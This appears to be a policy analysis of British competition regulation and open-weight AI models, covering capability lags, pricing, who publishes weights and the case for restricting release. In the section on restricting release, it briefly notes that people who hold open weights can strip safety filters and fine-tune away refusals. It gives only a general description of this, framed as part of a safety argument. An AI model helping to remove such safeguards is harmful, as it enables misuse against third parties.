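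Gurr's past at Amazon made the cloud decision especially sensitive. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software*, he recused himself and Justin Basini, the senior independent director, chaired the discussion. This dealt with his personal conflict of interest, but the board was still working under the government's steer.

Since January 2025, under its new chair, the CMA has designated Google and Apple, imposed binding rules on Google and proposed to designate Microsoft, which does not look like a general retreat. The change is clearest in its preference for voluntary commitments on cloud services and app stores, which work only as long as the companies expect tougher action if they break them. Since the CMA cannot fine Microsoft or Amazon for breaking a non-binding promise on egress fees, its main threat is still the cloud investigation that its own experts recommended in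 2025.

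## Whether open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta held closed ones in check

The CMA originally predicted that closed developers would have to keep their prices down as long as others kept publishing good open models. Its cases on cloud, search and office software concerned the services around a model, not the models themselves. Since 2025, economists and AI researchers have published enough data on capability, prices and use for a rough test of that prediction.

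If open models constrain closed developers, the best open models should be good enough for customers' work and cost less, and some customers should switch when the saving is large. Closed developers should also respond by cutting prices or offering a better model for the same price. Their response is the most direct evidence, since open models can constrain them even when few customers switch. It is also the hardest to identify, because closed developers compete with one another too, and nobody can observe what they would have charged without open models.

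### The gap in quality

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models lagged behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

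In October the research group Epoch AI had published a figure about twice as large as Kimi's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

Much of the difference comes from what the two measured. Barry tested only cybersecurity skills. For general capability, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The date also matters, because Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, after Barry's analysis. The model was 64 days behind that day and fell another day behind each day after, so its lag is two or three months depending on the date used.

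The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. One possible reason is that developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* adds that public benchmarks seem to miss many of the most impressive recent improvements in closed models.

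Two other measurements fall between these extremes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber skills of two slightly older open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

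| Source | Date | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, on average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
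| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, best open model that day | About 3 months |

The overall gap between open and closed models narrowed in 2024 and has not clearly narrowed since. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) tracked scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Open models took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed model in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. Epoch AI's later averages of three and four months are about the same. In *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) observed that open models have repeatedly caught up with earlier closed ones without materially taking the lead.

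How much a gap of three or four months matters depends on the task. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that people doing translation and role-play mostly chose models well below the frontier, while programmers chose models close to it. The gap therefore matters most for programming, which was the largest category and accounted for nearly half of recent use in their data.

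### Low prices and a small share of revenue

Nobody has complete figures on who uses which model. Closed developers keep theirs private, and businesses that run downloaded weights on their own computers don't report their use to anyone. Nagle and Yue used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. They recorded daily prices and use from May to September 2025 and matched them to benchmark scores. They measured use in tokens, the fragments of text that model developers bill by.

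Open models accounted for about 21% of tokens but only about 4% of revenue, almost entirely because they cost about a sixth as much per token as closed models. Adjusted for use, their GPQA scores were about 90% as high as those of closed models.

DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was cheap because sixteen companies offered the same weights and had to compete on price. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services offered Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

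Customers often paid more for a model that scored worse. Qwen 235B, an open model from Alibaba, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a coding test and on GPQA, where it scored 0.75 to GPT-4.1's 0.67. It cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimated that across the marketplace, an open model got 63% to 88% less use than a closed one with similar scores and price. The estimates were less certain when they let the effect of openness vary with the scores.

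Nagle and Yue then simulated customers replacing each closed model with a cheaper and better open one, wherever one existed. Average prices fell by about 70%, which would save $24.8 billion a year if extended to the whole market. That figure is very rough, because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market. The simulation also ignores every reason for choosing a closed model other than price and test scores, which Nagle and Yue acknowledge is unrealistic.

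A less prominent calculation in the same study is more relevant to the CMA's argument. If open models disappeared and their users had to move to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality, their extra spending would equal only 1% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue, partly because many open models already have cheaper closed alternatives, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. But the calculation holds closed prices fixed, so it leaves out the CMA's concern that closed developers would raise them once the open alternatives had gone.

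Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose until August 2025 and then fell, staying below 30%. A later snapshot in Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts it at 69.1%. If open models still cost a sixth as much as closed ones, that would give them about 27% of revenue. But they may now cost relatively more. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on another Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. At that ratio, the open share of revenue would be about 57%. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its figure gives open models a smaller price advantage than Nagle and Yue's does.

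A jump from under 30% to 69% is strong evidence that developers on OpenRouter will switch. But they are unusual customers, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy and many work at young software companies. A bank with a long contract and a security team that has approved only one supplier is likely to switch more slowly. OpenRouter's data also leave out models that businesses have fine-tuned for themselves, and the CMA had expected such fine-tuning to be one of the main uses of open weights.

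### Why customers pay more for a closed model

Tokens are often a small part of what a task costs, so a modest gap in quality can support a large gap in price. Suppose, using invented figures, that an automated programming job uses $2 of tokens with a closed model and 30 cents with an open one, but the open model fails five more times in every hundred jobs. If an engineer needs $50 worth of time to repair each failure, the open model adds an average of $2.50 per job in repairs and saves only $1.70 in tokens. A sensible customer would choose the closed model, even though the open one cuts spending on tokens by 85%.

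Benchmarks may also miss qualities that customers care about. Nagle and Yue suggest that closed models could be safer or less likely to make things up than their test scores show. They list several other possible explanations but cannot tell which matter most. A company may have spent months adjusting its prompts to suit one model. It may want a large supplier that it can hold legally responsible. Its managers may prefer a famous name, or may not have noticed that a cheaper and better model has come out.

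Some customers also misunderstand what using an open model involves. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared a foreign model would send their data abroad even if they ran it on their own computers. Running a Chinese model's weights on a server in Manchester does not in itself send anything to the developer. The concern makes more sense for a customer who uses DeepSeek's own online service. A model could also have hidden flaws wherever it runs, so caution about foreign weights is sometimes reasonable.

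Demirer and colleagues, who had data from Microsoft's Azure cloud as well as OpenRouter, found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month. Most of those that used several still gave one model over 90% of their work. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, concluded from earlier OpenRouter data that models differed enough for their providers to keep some pricing power.

The best evidence about British customers is the Open Loop report of February 2025 on competition in foundation models, but it has a conflict of interest. Meta created the Open Loop programme and ran it with the consultancy Accenture, while it was promoting its own open Llama models. The researchers surveyed and interviewed 14 organisations in Britain, including public bodies, and asked them to rate statements about models on a five-point scale.

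The organisations rated open models higher than closed ones for transparency and accountability (4.4 against 3.2) and for ease of development (4.1 against 3.6). They rated the two almost equally on security and privacy. But they found open models harder to staff and integrate, because fine-tuning takes specialists whom public bodies in particular struggle to hire. They were also unsure who would be responsible if an open model caused harm.

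Only one of the 14 organisations had experience with fully open models, which the survey listed separately from models that people can merely download. When the programme began, none was highly familiar with the CMA's principles, and five knew little or nothing about them. Open Loop recommended that the CMA encourage businesses to adopt open models, which would have suited Meta. With so few participants, the scores are more useful as a list of plausible obstacles than as a measure of British opinion.

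### What happened to closed prices after R1

DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering, in January 2025. It rivalled OpenAI's closed o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. If open models force closed developers to lower their prices, R1 should have led them to cut prices.

Demirer and colleagues found little sign of a general price cut. Most closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI kept their launch price while they were on sale. Weighted by use, the chance that a closed model's price changed in a given week was 0.9%, against 10.5% for an open one. The range of prices across all models had fallen sharply between mid-2023 and early 2024, before R1, and stayed fairly stable afterwards. There were exceptions, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of its o3 reasoning model in June 2025, but that came five months after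 R1, when OpenAI also faced strong closed rivals.

List prices may be a poor measure of competitive pressure because they don't reflect improvements in the models. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it was a better model. By late 2025, a model as good as the best of 2023 cost about a thousandth of what that earlier model had. Open models probably contributed to this fall, but so did better chips and software, and competition among closed developers. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of usage on OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

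The evidence that open models constrain closed ones is stronger at the cheap end of the market. Closed developers sell small models there at prices close to those of open ones, and sometimes lower, as Nagle and Yue's calculation about disappearing open models showed. If Google charged much more for Flash Lite, a customer could easily find an open model to do the same work. Customers who want the most capable model have no open equivalent for the first few months, so developers can charge more for it. By the time an open model catches up, many of those customers have moved on to the next closed one.

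This division would explain why open models of the same measured quality can be about 90% cheaper without pulling closed prices down to their level. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the 2026 version of the study, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, still puts the discount at about 90%. A difference that large could hardly last if customers considered the two kinds of model interchangeable. Nagle and Yue think cheap open models probably do limit closed prices, but they cannot rule out other explanations, such as closed developers selling below cost to drive rivals out. The 2025 study had four authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon. Both companies sell access to closed models, though the finding that closed models are much more expensive does little to favour either company.

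### Who still publishes weights

The CMA doubted in 2023 that developers would keep releasing strong open models. Such releases have continued, but mostly from different developers. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, includes a timeline of key releases. Of the eight from 2023 and 2024, four came from Meta, two from Mistral and two from DeepSeek. Of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, nine came from Chinese companies and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss, the company's first open language model in years.

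Meta's decline is the most striking change, because the CMA had built much of its argument on LLaMA. The last Meta model on Lambert's timeline is Llama 3.1, from July 2024. By Raschka's measure, its largest version was 71 days behind the best closed models, compared with 130 days for R1. Meta has since moved to a new family called Muse. Lambert lists "Llama/Muse" among families with open weights, but his timeline includes no Muse release. Raschka ranked Ergo first among American open models in December 2026, so either Meta had not released the weights of its best Muse models, or those models scored lower than Ergo. Either way, a newcomer looking for the strongest open model would no longer start with Meta.

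Mistral, which the CMA had cited as a company that opened its early models and closed its later ones, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December, even though it sells access to closed models and had no obvious need to give one away. Companies can evidently switch between open and closed releases within a couple of years, so a regulator cannot count on any single company to supply open models.

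By December 2025, 75 developers had released open models on OpenRouter, compared with ten that had released closed ones. But Interconnects notes that customers mostly use only a few of the open models. Competitive pressure on closed models at the frontier depends on even fewer open-model developers, led in 2026 by Moonshot and Z.ai.

### Dependence on Chinese developers and American chips

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face to estimate what developers gain from openness. The immediate benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so developers must be counting on a later return. This fits the CMA's concern about investors. A company that publishes its model to win future business may stop once it has that business, or if it runs out of money first.

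Little is known about how Chinese developers cover the difference. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, considers two possibilities. One is state support, which outsiders cannot easily measure. The other is distillation, which means training on a stronger model's output, as was done for Alpaca and Vicuna. If Chinese companies rely on it heavily, closed developers are paying for part of open models' progress. Open models would then struggle to overtake closed ones, and would fall further behind if closed developers stopped the copying. In Interconnects' view, distillation is already getting harder, because the most useful lessons now lie in training tasks and environments, which closed developers can hide more easily than their models' answers.

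Computing power is the other weak point. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies have partly got round this by renting American chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for data centres that use advanced chips to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster reports. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power completely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

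Slower releases would leave customers with open models that are, on average, further behind closed ones. If each new Kimi model still arrived about two months behind the closed frontier, its lag would grow to eight months before the next release on a six-month schedule, and to 14 months on a yearly one. Other open developers would release some models in between, but the Chinese ones face the same restrictions.

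A British business could therefore depend on an American decision about chips even if it used no American models. The weights it had downloaded would still work, but without newer models to replace them, the business would gradually lose its bargaining power over closed developers. American policy could also affect the supply more directly. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

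The CMA reasonably doubted whether openness would last, but so far openness has lasted. The CMA expected a more concentrated market to leave powerful developers with little reason to publish weights. Instead, several companies behind the leaders published theirs, perhaps because offering a free model is one of the few ways to win customers from a better one. That motive may well continue as long as some companies are trying to catch up.

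### Whether openness can prevent concentration

Economists who study the industry's costs tend to doubt that open models constrain closed ones. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers, but identify economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. They also examine the risk of the market tipping towards one firm and the effects of vertical integration. Free weights do little to offset the economies of scale and scope because, as Widder, West and Whittaker pointed out, releasing weights does not cover the cost of training a successor.

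Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj reach a similar conclusion by a different route in *Old Moats for New Models* (2025). They ask whether a company can keep its discoveries secret, and whether rivals need other assets, such as computing power and access to customers, to profit from them. Even if ideas about AI spread easily, established firms can protect themselves by controlling those assets. They suggest that the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that uses openness against its competitors.

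Meta fitted that description well in 2023 and 2024, and its retreat shows the weakness of the arrangement. Alibaba may now play a similar part. Moonshot and DeepSeek fit it less well, since neither is a giant with a large older business to protect. Their success is some evidence against the view that only the richest firms can produce competitive open models, though questions about distillation and state support make it hard to know how much they achieved on their own.

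Nagle and Yue's results suggest that companies that only use models could save a lot of money, and more recent figures from OpenRouter suggest that some have begun to do so. Interconnects predicts that both sides will be partly right, with a few closed developers forming an oligopoly like today's cloud market and many companies sharing thinner profits in a larger open economy. That would only partly reassure a competition authority, given what the CMA's own experts concluded about the cloud market in 2025.

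## The Lords inquiry, the government's response and the case for restricting release

A developer cannot recall open weights once it has published them. This protects customers, but it also prevents the developer from correcting a mistake if, for example, it learns a month later that the model can help people commit serious crimes.

### The case for restricting release

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made this argument in detail in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published in September 2023 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. They accepted that openness had greatly benefited software and that developers could publish most AI models with little risk. But they worried that a few highly capable models, which they expected soon, might help people with little expertise carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons.

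To prevent such misuse, the developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor for suspicious use and close accounts. If a new danger appears, the developer can correct or withdraw the model. The developer cannot enforce these measures on someone who has the weights. That person can delete the filters and remove the trained refusals with cheap fine-tuning. Seger and colleagues pointed out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a single line of code. When a model runs on private hardware, nobody else can see what the user is doing with it.

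Supporters of open release often reply that outsiders find and repair flaws in open software. Seger and colleagues doubted that this argument applies to the most capable models. When programmers repair a flaw in a web browser, users install the new version and attacks that relied on the flaw stop working, but a criminal who has a dangerous model has no reason to install a safer one. Knowing how a model helps an attacker also does little to protect victims if the only defence is a new vaccine or new software in every hospital.

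The argument for restricting release is most persuasive when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are public, which is a reason to wait even if the model is probably safe. Tests at release may also miss abilities that users discover when they fine-tune the model or connect it to other software.

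Seger and colleagues recommended that developers assess the risks before publishing weights, and consider alternatives that keep some of the benefits, such as releasing a model gradually or giving researchers special access. They did not propose a ban on open models, but they wanted governments to oversee them and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough. These recommendations do not settle how much danger is too much, and delaying a release also withholds the model from people who would have used it well.

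### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published in February 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues agreed that developers can neither recall published weights nor monitor how people use them. But they argued that policy should depend on marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. An open model that writes convincing fraudulent emails adds little risk if fraudsters can already write such emails and email providers block most of them.

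"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposed assessing each threat in six steps. A researcher should identify the threat, measure the risk that exists without open models, describe existing defences, show how much risk open models add, consider how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. The paper checked earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse against these steps and found that most had skipped several. It concluded that the research could not yet show how much risk open models added.

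Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless thought that open image generators had already added considerably to the harm from sexual images made without consent. They considered the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders could run the same searches. That judgement concerned the models of early 2024, which were much weaker than today's. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The discovery helped defenders, but an attacker with a similar model could have looked for the same flaw.

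Kapoor and colleagues thought that neither the risks nor the benefits of openness had yet been properly measured. They recommended that researchers measure marginal risk and that competition regulators measure the economic benefits, and named the CMA's review as a start on the latter. They also said that developers should make clear which safety duties are theirs and which fall to the firms that build on their models, and that policymakers should consider how a proposed rule would affect open developers before adopting it.

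The US agency NTIA adopted the same test in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that President Biden had ordered. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It advised against restricting the open models then available and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence of risk and be ready to act on it, if necessary by restricting access to weights.

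Monitoring of this kind can work because open models trail closed ones, so a government can study a dangerous ability in a closed model before anyone can download a model that has it. But the lag is only three to ten months on recent estimates, which is little time to pass a law.

A test based on marginal risk can also miss a gradual increase. If each of ten successive open models makes an attack 10% easier than the one before, the attack ends up about 2.6 times as easy, but a regulator that compares each model only with its predecessor will see ten small changes. To detect the total increase, the regulator would also have to compare each model with a fixed starting point.

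Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Seger and colleagues would place it on the developer of a highly capable model, who would have to show that release is safe enough, because a mistaken release cannot be undone. Kapoor and colleagues would expect those who want a restriction to show what harm it would prevent, since restrictions have drawbacks too.

### The Lords inquiry

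The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee tried to weigh both concerns in *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, a few months after the government published its own papers on the risks of frontier AI. The committee questioned 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence. It observed that people's arguments about openness depended partly on their interests.

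The evidence supports that observation. Microsoft and Google said they generally favoured open technology but wanted more safeguards on powerful open models, which would have competed with their own. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which published its weights, recalled that weak action on digital competition had led to "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Mistral, warned against a "government-protected cartel" justified by speculative claims about risk. The committee could not treat any of these parties as neutral, though their interests did not make their arguments wrong.

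On safety, the committee accepted much of Seger and colleagues' case and cited them on the point that nobody can undo a release. It found that the spread of highly capable open models posed a credible security risk, but thought a complete ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. Many open models would be hosted abroad, and closed models were not perfectly secure either, because spies, hackers or disgruntled employees could take the weights.

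The committee asked the government's new AI Safety Institute to find ways of identifying and tracking models after release, and to review how far developers could safely publish the weights, code and training data of some types of model. It also recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in financial damage. It considered one unlikely within three years, but warned that nobody had agreed what the warning signs would be.

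Later that month, Kapoor and colleagues described a weakness that applied to part of the committee's evidence. The committee had cited a 2023 study by Kevin Esvelt and others as evidence that language models could already help users identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The study had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show how much the models had added.

The committee was just as concerned about regulatory capture, which happens when rules come to serve the firms they apply to instead of the public. Lobbying can cause it, and so can officials' dependence on a few companies for technical advice. Capture can easily happen through safety rules, because a large firm can sincerely support a rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. But capture can also favour open developers. Meta and IBM were backing an alliance to promote openness, and Getty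 Images, which licenses photographs, warned the committee against exempting open models from obligations that applied to everyone else.

To guard against regulatory capture, the committee recommended that the government measure the effect of new policies on competition, have outsiders challenge its decisions, train officials in the technology and consult publicly on technical standards. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, suggested no new safeguards when the committee asked what his department was doing, but he stressed the importance of removing barriers for smaller companies.

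The committee's main recommendation on markets was to make competition an explicit aim of the government's AI policy. Of Britain's roughly 3,170 AI companies, 88% were small or very small. The committee thought they would gain most from a mixture of open and closed models. It did not want the government to favour either kind, but it said regulation should not stifle providers of "low-risk" open models.

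That qualification leaves out the hardest case, a model capable enough to be both very useful to new firms and dangerous. Camrose came closer to addressing it in his evidence, when he said that the government would be "very much in favour" of open models if they could be frozen in their current state, but that he was worried about what the next generation would let criminals do.

The committee also considered open models unlikely to overtake the best closed ones within three years. They had not done so by December 2026, two months before that period ended.

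### The government's position and the CMA's answer

On 6 February 2024, four days after the Lords report, the government published its response to the consultation on its AI White Paper. It acknowledged that open release benefited innovation, transparency and accountability, but said these benefits had to be balanced against the need to reduce risks. It saw growing agreement that the most powerful systems needed testing before release, including those that developers meant to publish openly, but it did not require such tests. It said binding rules might eventually be necessary for the few developers of the most capable general models, and suggested computing power and measured capability as possible ways to identify them.

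In April, the CMA responded to the government's remark about balance by saying that closed and open models both carry risks and both need effective technical and policy measures to reduce them. It did not say that the risks were equally large or that the same measures would work for both. Users can remove a filter supplied with downloaded weights, for example, but not one that runs on OpenAI's servers.

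In its longer report, the CMA added that regulation should not place "a disproportionate burden" on open models. Everyone can accept that, because it doesn't settle how heavy a burden would be disproportionate. If an open model is more dangerous than a closed one of the same ability, a heavier burden may be proportionate.

The CMA objected to losing open models only if customers had less choice as a result, so it might accept a rule that kept one dangerous model off the market while several good alternatives remained. But it also asked that policy interventions not come at the expense of diversity and choice, and it attached no such condition to that request. A government could cite the first statement to justify restricting a particular release, though the developer could cite the second in response.

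The CMA fully endorsed the Lords committee's call to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy. It also repeated its 2023 warning about burdensome rules, adding that only large firms might be able to comply with them and that firms with "disruptive business models" could suffer. Developers that give their model weights away would be an obvious example of such firms, though the CMA did not name any rule or firm.

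The CMA thought safety and competition could support each other. It argued that targeted, proportionate rules can make people more confident in AI products, and so more willing to try one from an unfamiliar firm. Competition can in turn push developers to make their models safer and more accurate.

This is plausible for faults that customers notice. A law firm that finds invented cases in its chatbot's answers can move to a more reliable one. But the victim of a fraud is not a customer of the company whose model the fraudster used, so cannot punish that company by switching. Evidence the CMA heard suggests another limit, which is that competition gave developers strong reasons to publish information about their models' performance but much weaker reasons to disclose the models' weaknesses. Competition may therefore improve reliability without doing much to prevent misuse.

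### Who answers for an open model's output

Stakeholders disagreed about the safety of open models when the CMA consulted on its principle of accountability. One developer said that closed models allow safety systems at several layers and monitoring for harm, whereas malicious users can remove an open model's protections, fine-tune it for harmful purposes and run it unobserved. Another stakeholder said that open models promote accountability in a different way. Although the developer cannot monitor them, outsiders can examine the model and its documentation and report faults, which helps to improve later versions. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, had argued that verifying many claims about a model's abilities requires access to its weights.

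These arguments concern different dangers. Outside scrutiny helps an honest business discover that a model is inaccurate or biased, but it does not stop a criminal who knows what the model can do from using it. The CMA reported both views without choosing between them or naming who held them.

It then drew three diagrams of how responsibility for a model's output might be divided between the developer and the deployer (the business that puts the model into a product).

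| How the model reaches users | What the developer controls | What the deployer controls |
|---|---|---|
| One integrated firm | Training and the finished product | The same firm does both jobs |
| API or paid licence | Pre-training and access to the model | Its own fine-tuning data and how it uses the model |
| Open-source release | Pre-training and the information published with the model | Modifications, new data and the finished product |

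Under the CMA's principle, firms should take responsibility for what they control. A start-up that fine-tunes an open model for mortgage advice would therefore be responsible for its own changes and for what it tells customers, while the original developer would be responsible for the training and for describing the model's limits accurately. Using an open model gives the start-up more control and therefore more responsibility. This fits what organisations told Open Loop in 2025, that they were unsure who would be liable if an open model caused harm.

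The diagrams were meant for ordinary mistakes and work well for them, but they do not fit deliberate misuse, because a fraudster who downloads a model is both deployer and user and will not accept responsibility. One stakeholder suggested that the law should punish such people as it punishes those who install malicious software. The CMA agreed that users might be accountable for their conduct, but said that developers and deployers should take possible misuse into account when they design their systems. The most important thing an open developer controls is whether to publish its model. The CMA did not say whether its principle could ever require a developer not to publish.

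### How a safety rule can affect competition

The CMA's warning about burdensome rules groups together three effects that need different remedies. A rule may cost small firms relatively more to follow, deprive later firms of a free model to build on, or attach conditions to a release that make the model less useful.

The cost of compliance is the easiest to calculate. Suppose, using invented figures, that every developer must pay for a £5 million safety test before releasing a model. A company with revenue of £5 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the test, while a company with revenue of £20 million would spend 25% and probably have to give up. The large company might even welcome the rule, because losing several competitors could be worth more to it than £5 million.

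A government can avoid much of this by applying the rule only above a threshold. A computing threshold would cover models trained with more than a certain number of calculations, and a capability threshold would cover models that can do certain dangerous things. In the table, the large company trains a model above both thresholds, one small company trains a modest model below both, and another fine-tunes a powerful open model that is above both. Under the capability threshold, every firm pays £100,000 for a preliminary test, and firms whose models exceed the threshold also pay for the full test.

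| Rule | £5 billion company | £20 million company, own small model | £20 million company, fine-tunes a powerful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model needs the test | 0.1% of revenue | 25% | 25% |
| Computing threshold, only the original developer pays | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Computing threshold, fine-tuned versions count as new models | 0.1% | 0% | 25% |
| Capability threshold | 0.1% | 0.5% | 25.5% |

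Either threshold exempts a small company that trains its own modest model. Whether a company that fine-tunes a powerful model is also exempt depends on how the law treats modified versions, so that rule is very important for the kind of entry the CMA wanted to encourage. Under its 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission generally treats a firm that modifies a model as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Nearly everyone who fine-tunes falls below that level, including someone who uses little computing to remove a model's refusals.

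A computing threshold lets developers know before training whether they will have to comply. But the amount of computing is a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. A capability threshold targets the danger directly, but it depends on tests good enough to detect that danger.

Neither threshold prevents the loss of a free model. A rule that applies only to the largest developers can still harm small firms if one of those developers responds by keeping its new model closed. The developer would lose very little, but start-ups would no longer have that model to build on, and few of them could afford to pre-train their own.

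How much start-ups lose from a restriction depends on how good the next best open model is. If it is almost as good as the restricted one, start-ups can use it instead, but so can criminals, so the restriction also prevents little harm. An open release tends to add most to both competition and risk when it is the first to offer a new level of ability. The conflict between the two is much milder for most later releases, so a government that restricted only the first model at each new level could leave most open models alone.

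Conditions on release are a compromise, but they have drawbacks. A government might require a developer to offer a model as a monitored service for 90 days before publishing its weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models, by Raschka's measure, when the company published its weights in November 2026. A further 90 days' delay would have put it 154 days behind and reduced the pressure on closed developers' prices, but testers would have had three months to find dangers while the developer could still act on them. A licence that forbids dangerous uses is a worse option, because criminals would ignore it and the honest businesses that followed it might have to pay lawyers to interpret it.

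### British policy by December 2026

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, Britain still had no law dedicated to the safety of frontier models, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was not a regulator. It tested models only with their developers' agreement and could not insist on seeing a model before release.

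The committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of powers to obtain access to models or halt their deployment, and insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release". It was particularly concerned about Chinese open models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control once published. It expected these models to spread faster through the economy because of these qualities, which were much the same as those the CMA had valued in open models.

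In 2024 the Lords committee had told the government that it was focusing too much on a narrow view of AI safety. The Commons committee wanted much more legislation, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It argued that businesses and the public will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, which is similar to the CMA's claim that safety rules can support markets.

In October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. A few days later, the AI minister promised greater safeguards, according to Woollacott (2026) in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*.

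The most concrete step was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in mid-October. Smith, who opposes it, writes that it would allow the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. If an energy company or data centre used a product built on an open model, the law could cover both the model and its developer as critical suppliers. That could be awkward for an open developer, which may not know that the energy company is using its model and earns nothing from that use. As Smith describes it, however, the amendment would not prohibit publishing weights. The Commons committee's report, published more than three weeks after the date set for debating the amendment, still listed access to models among the powers Britain lacked.

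Ministers have since argued against going further alone. The government intends to seek international agreement on safeguards during its G20 presidency in 2027 before it introduces a dedicated law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, telling the BBC that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The interview followed a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

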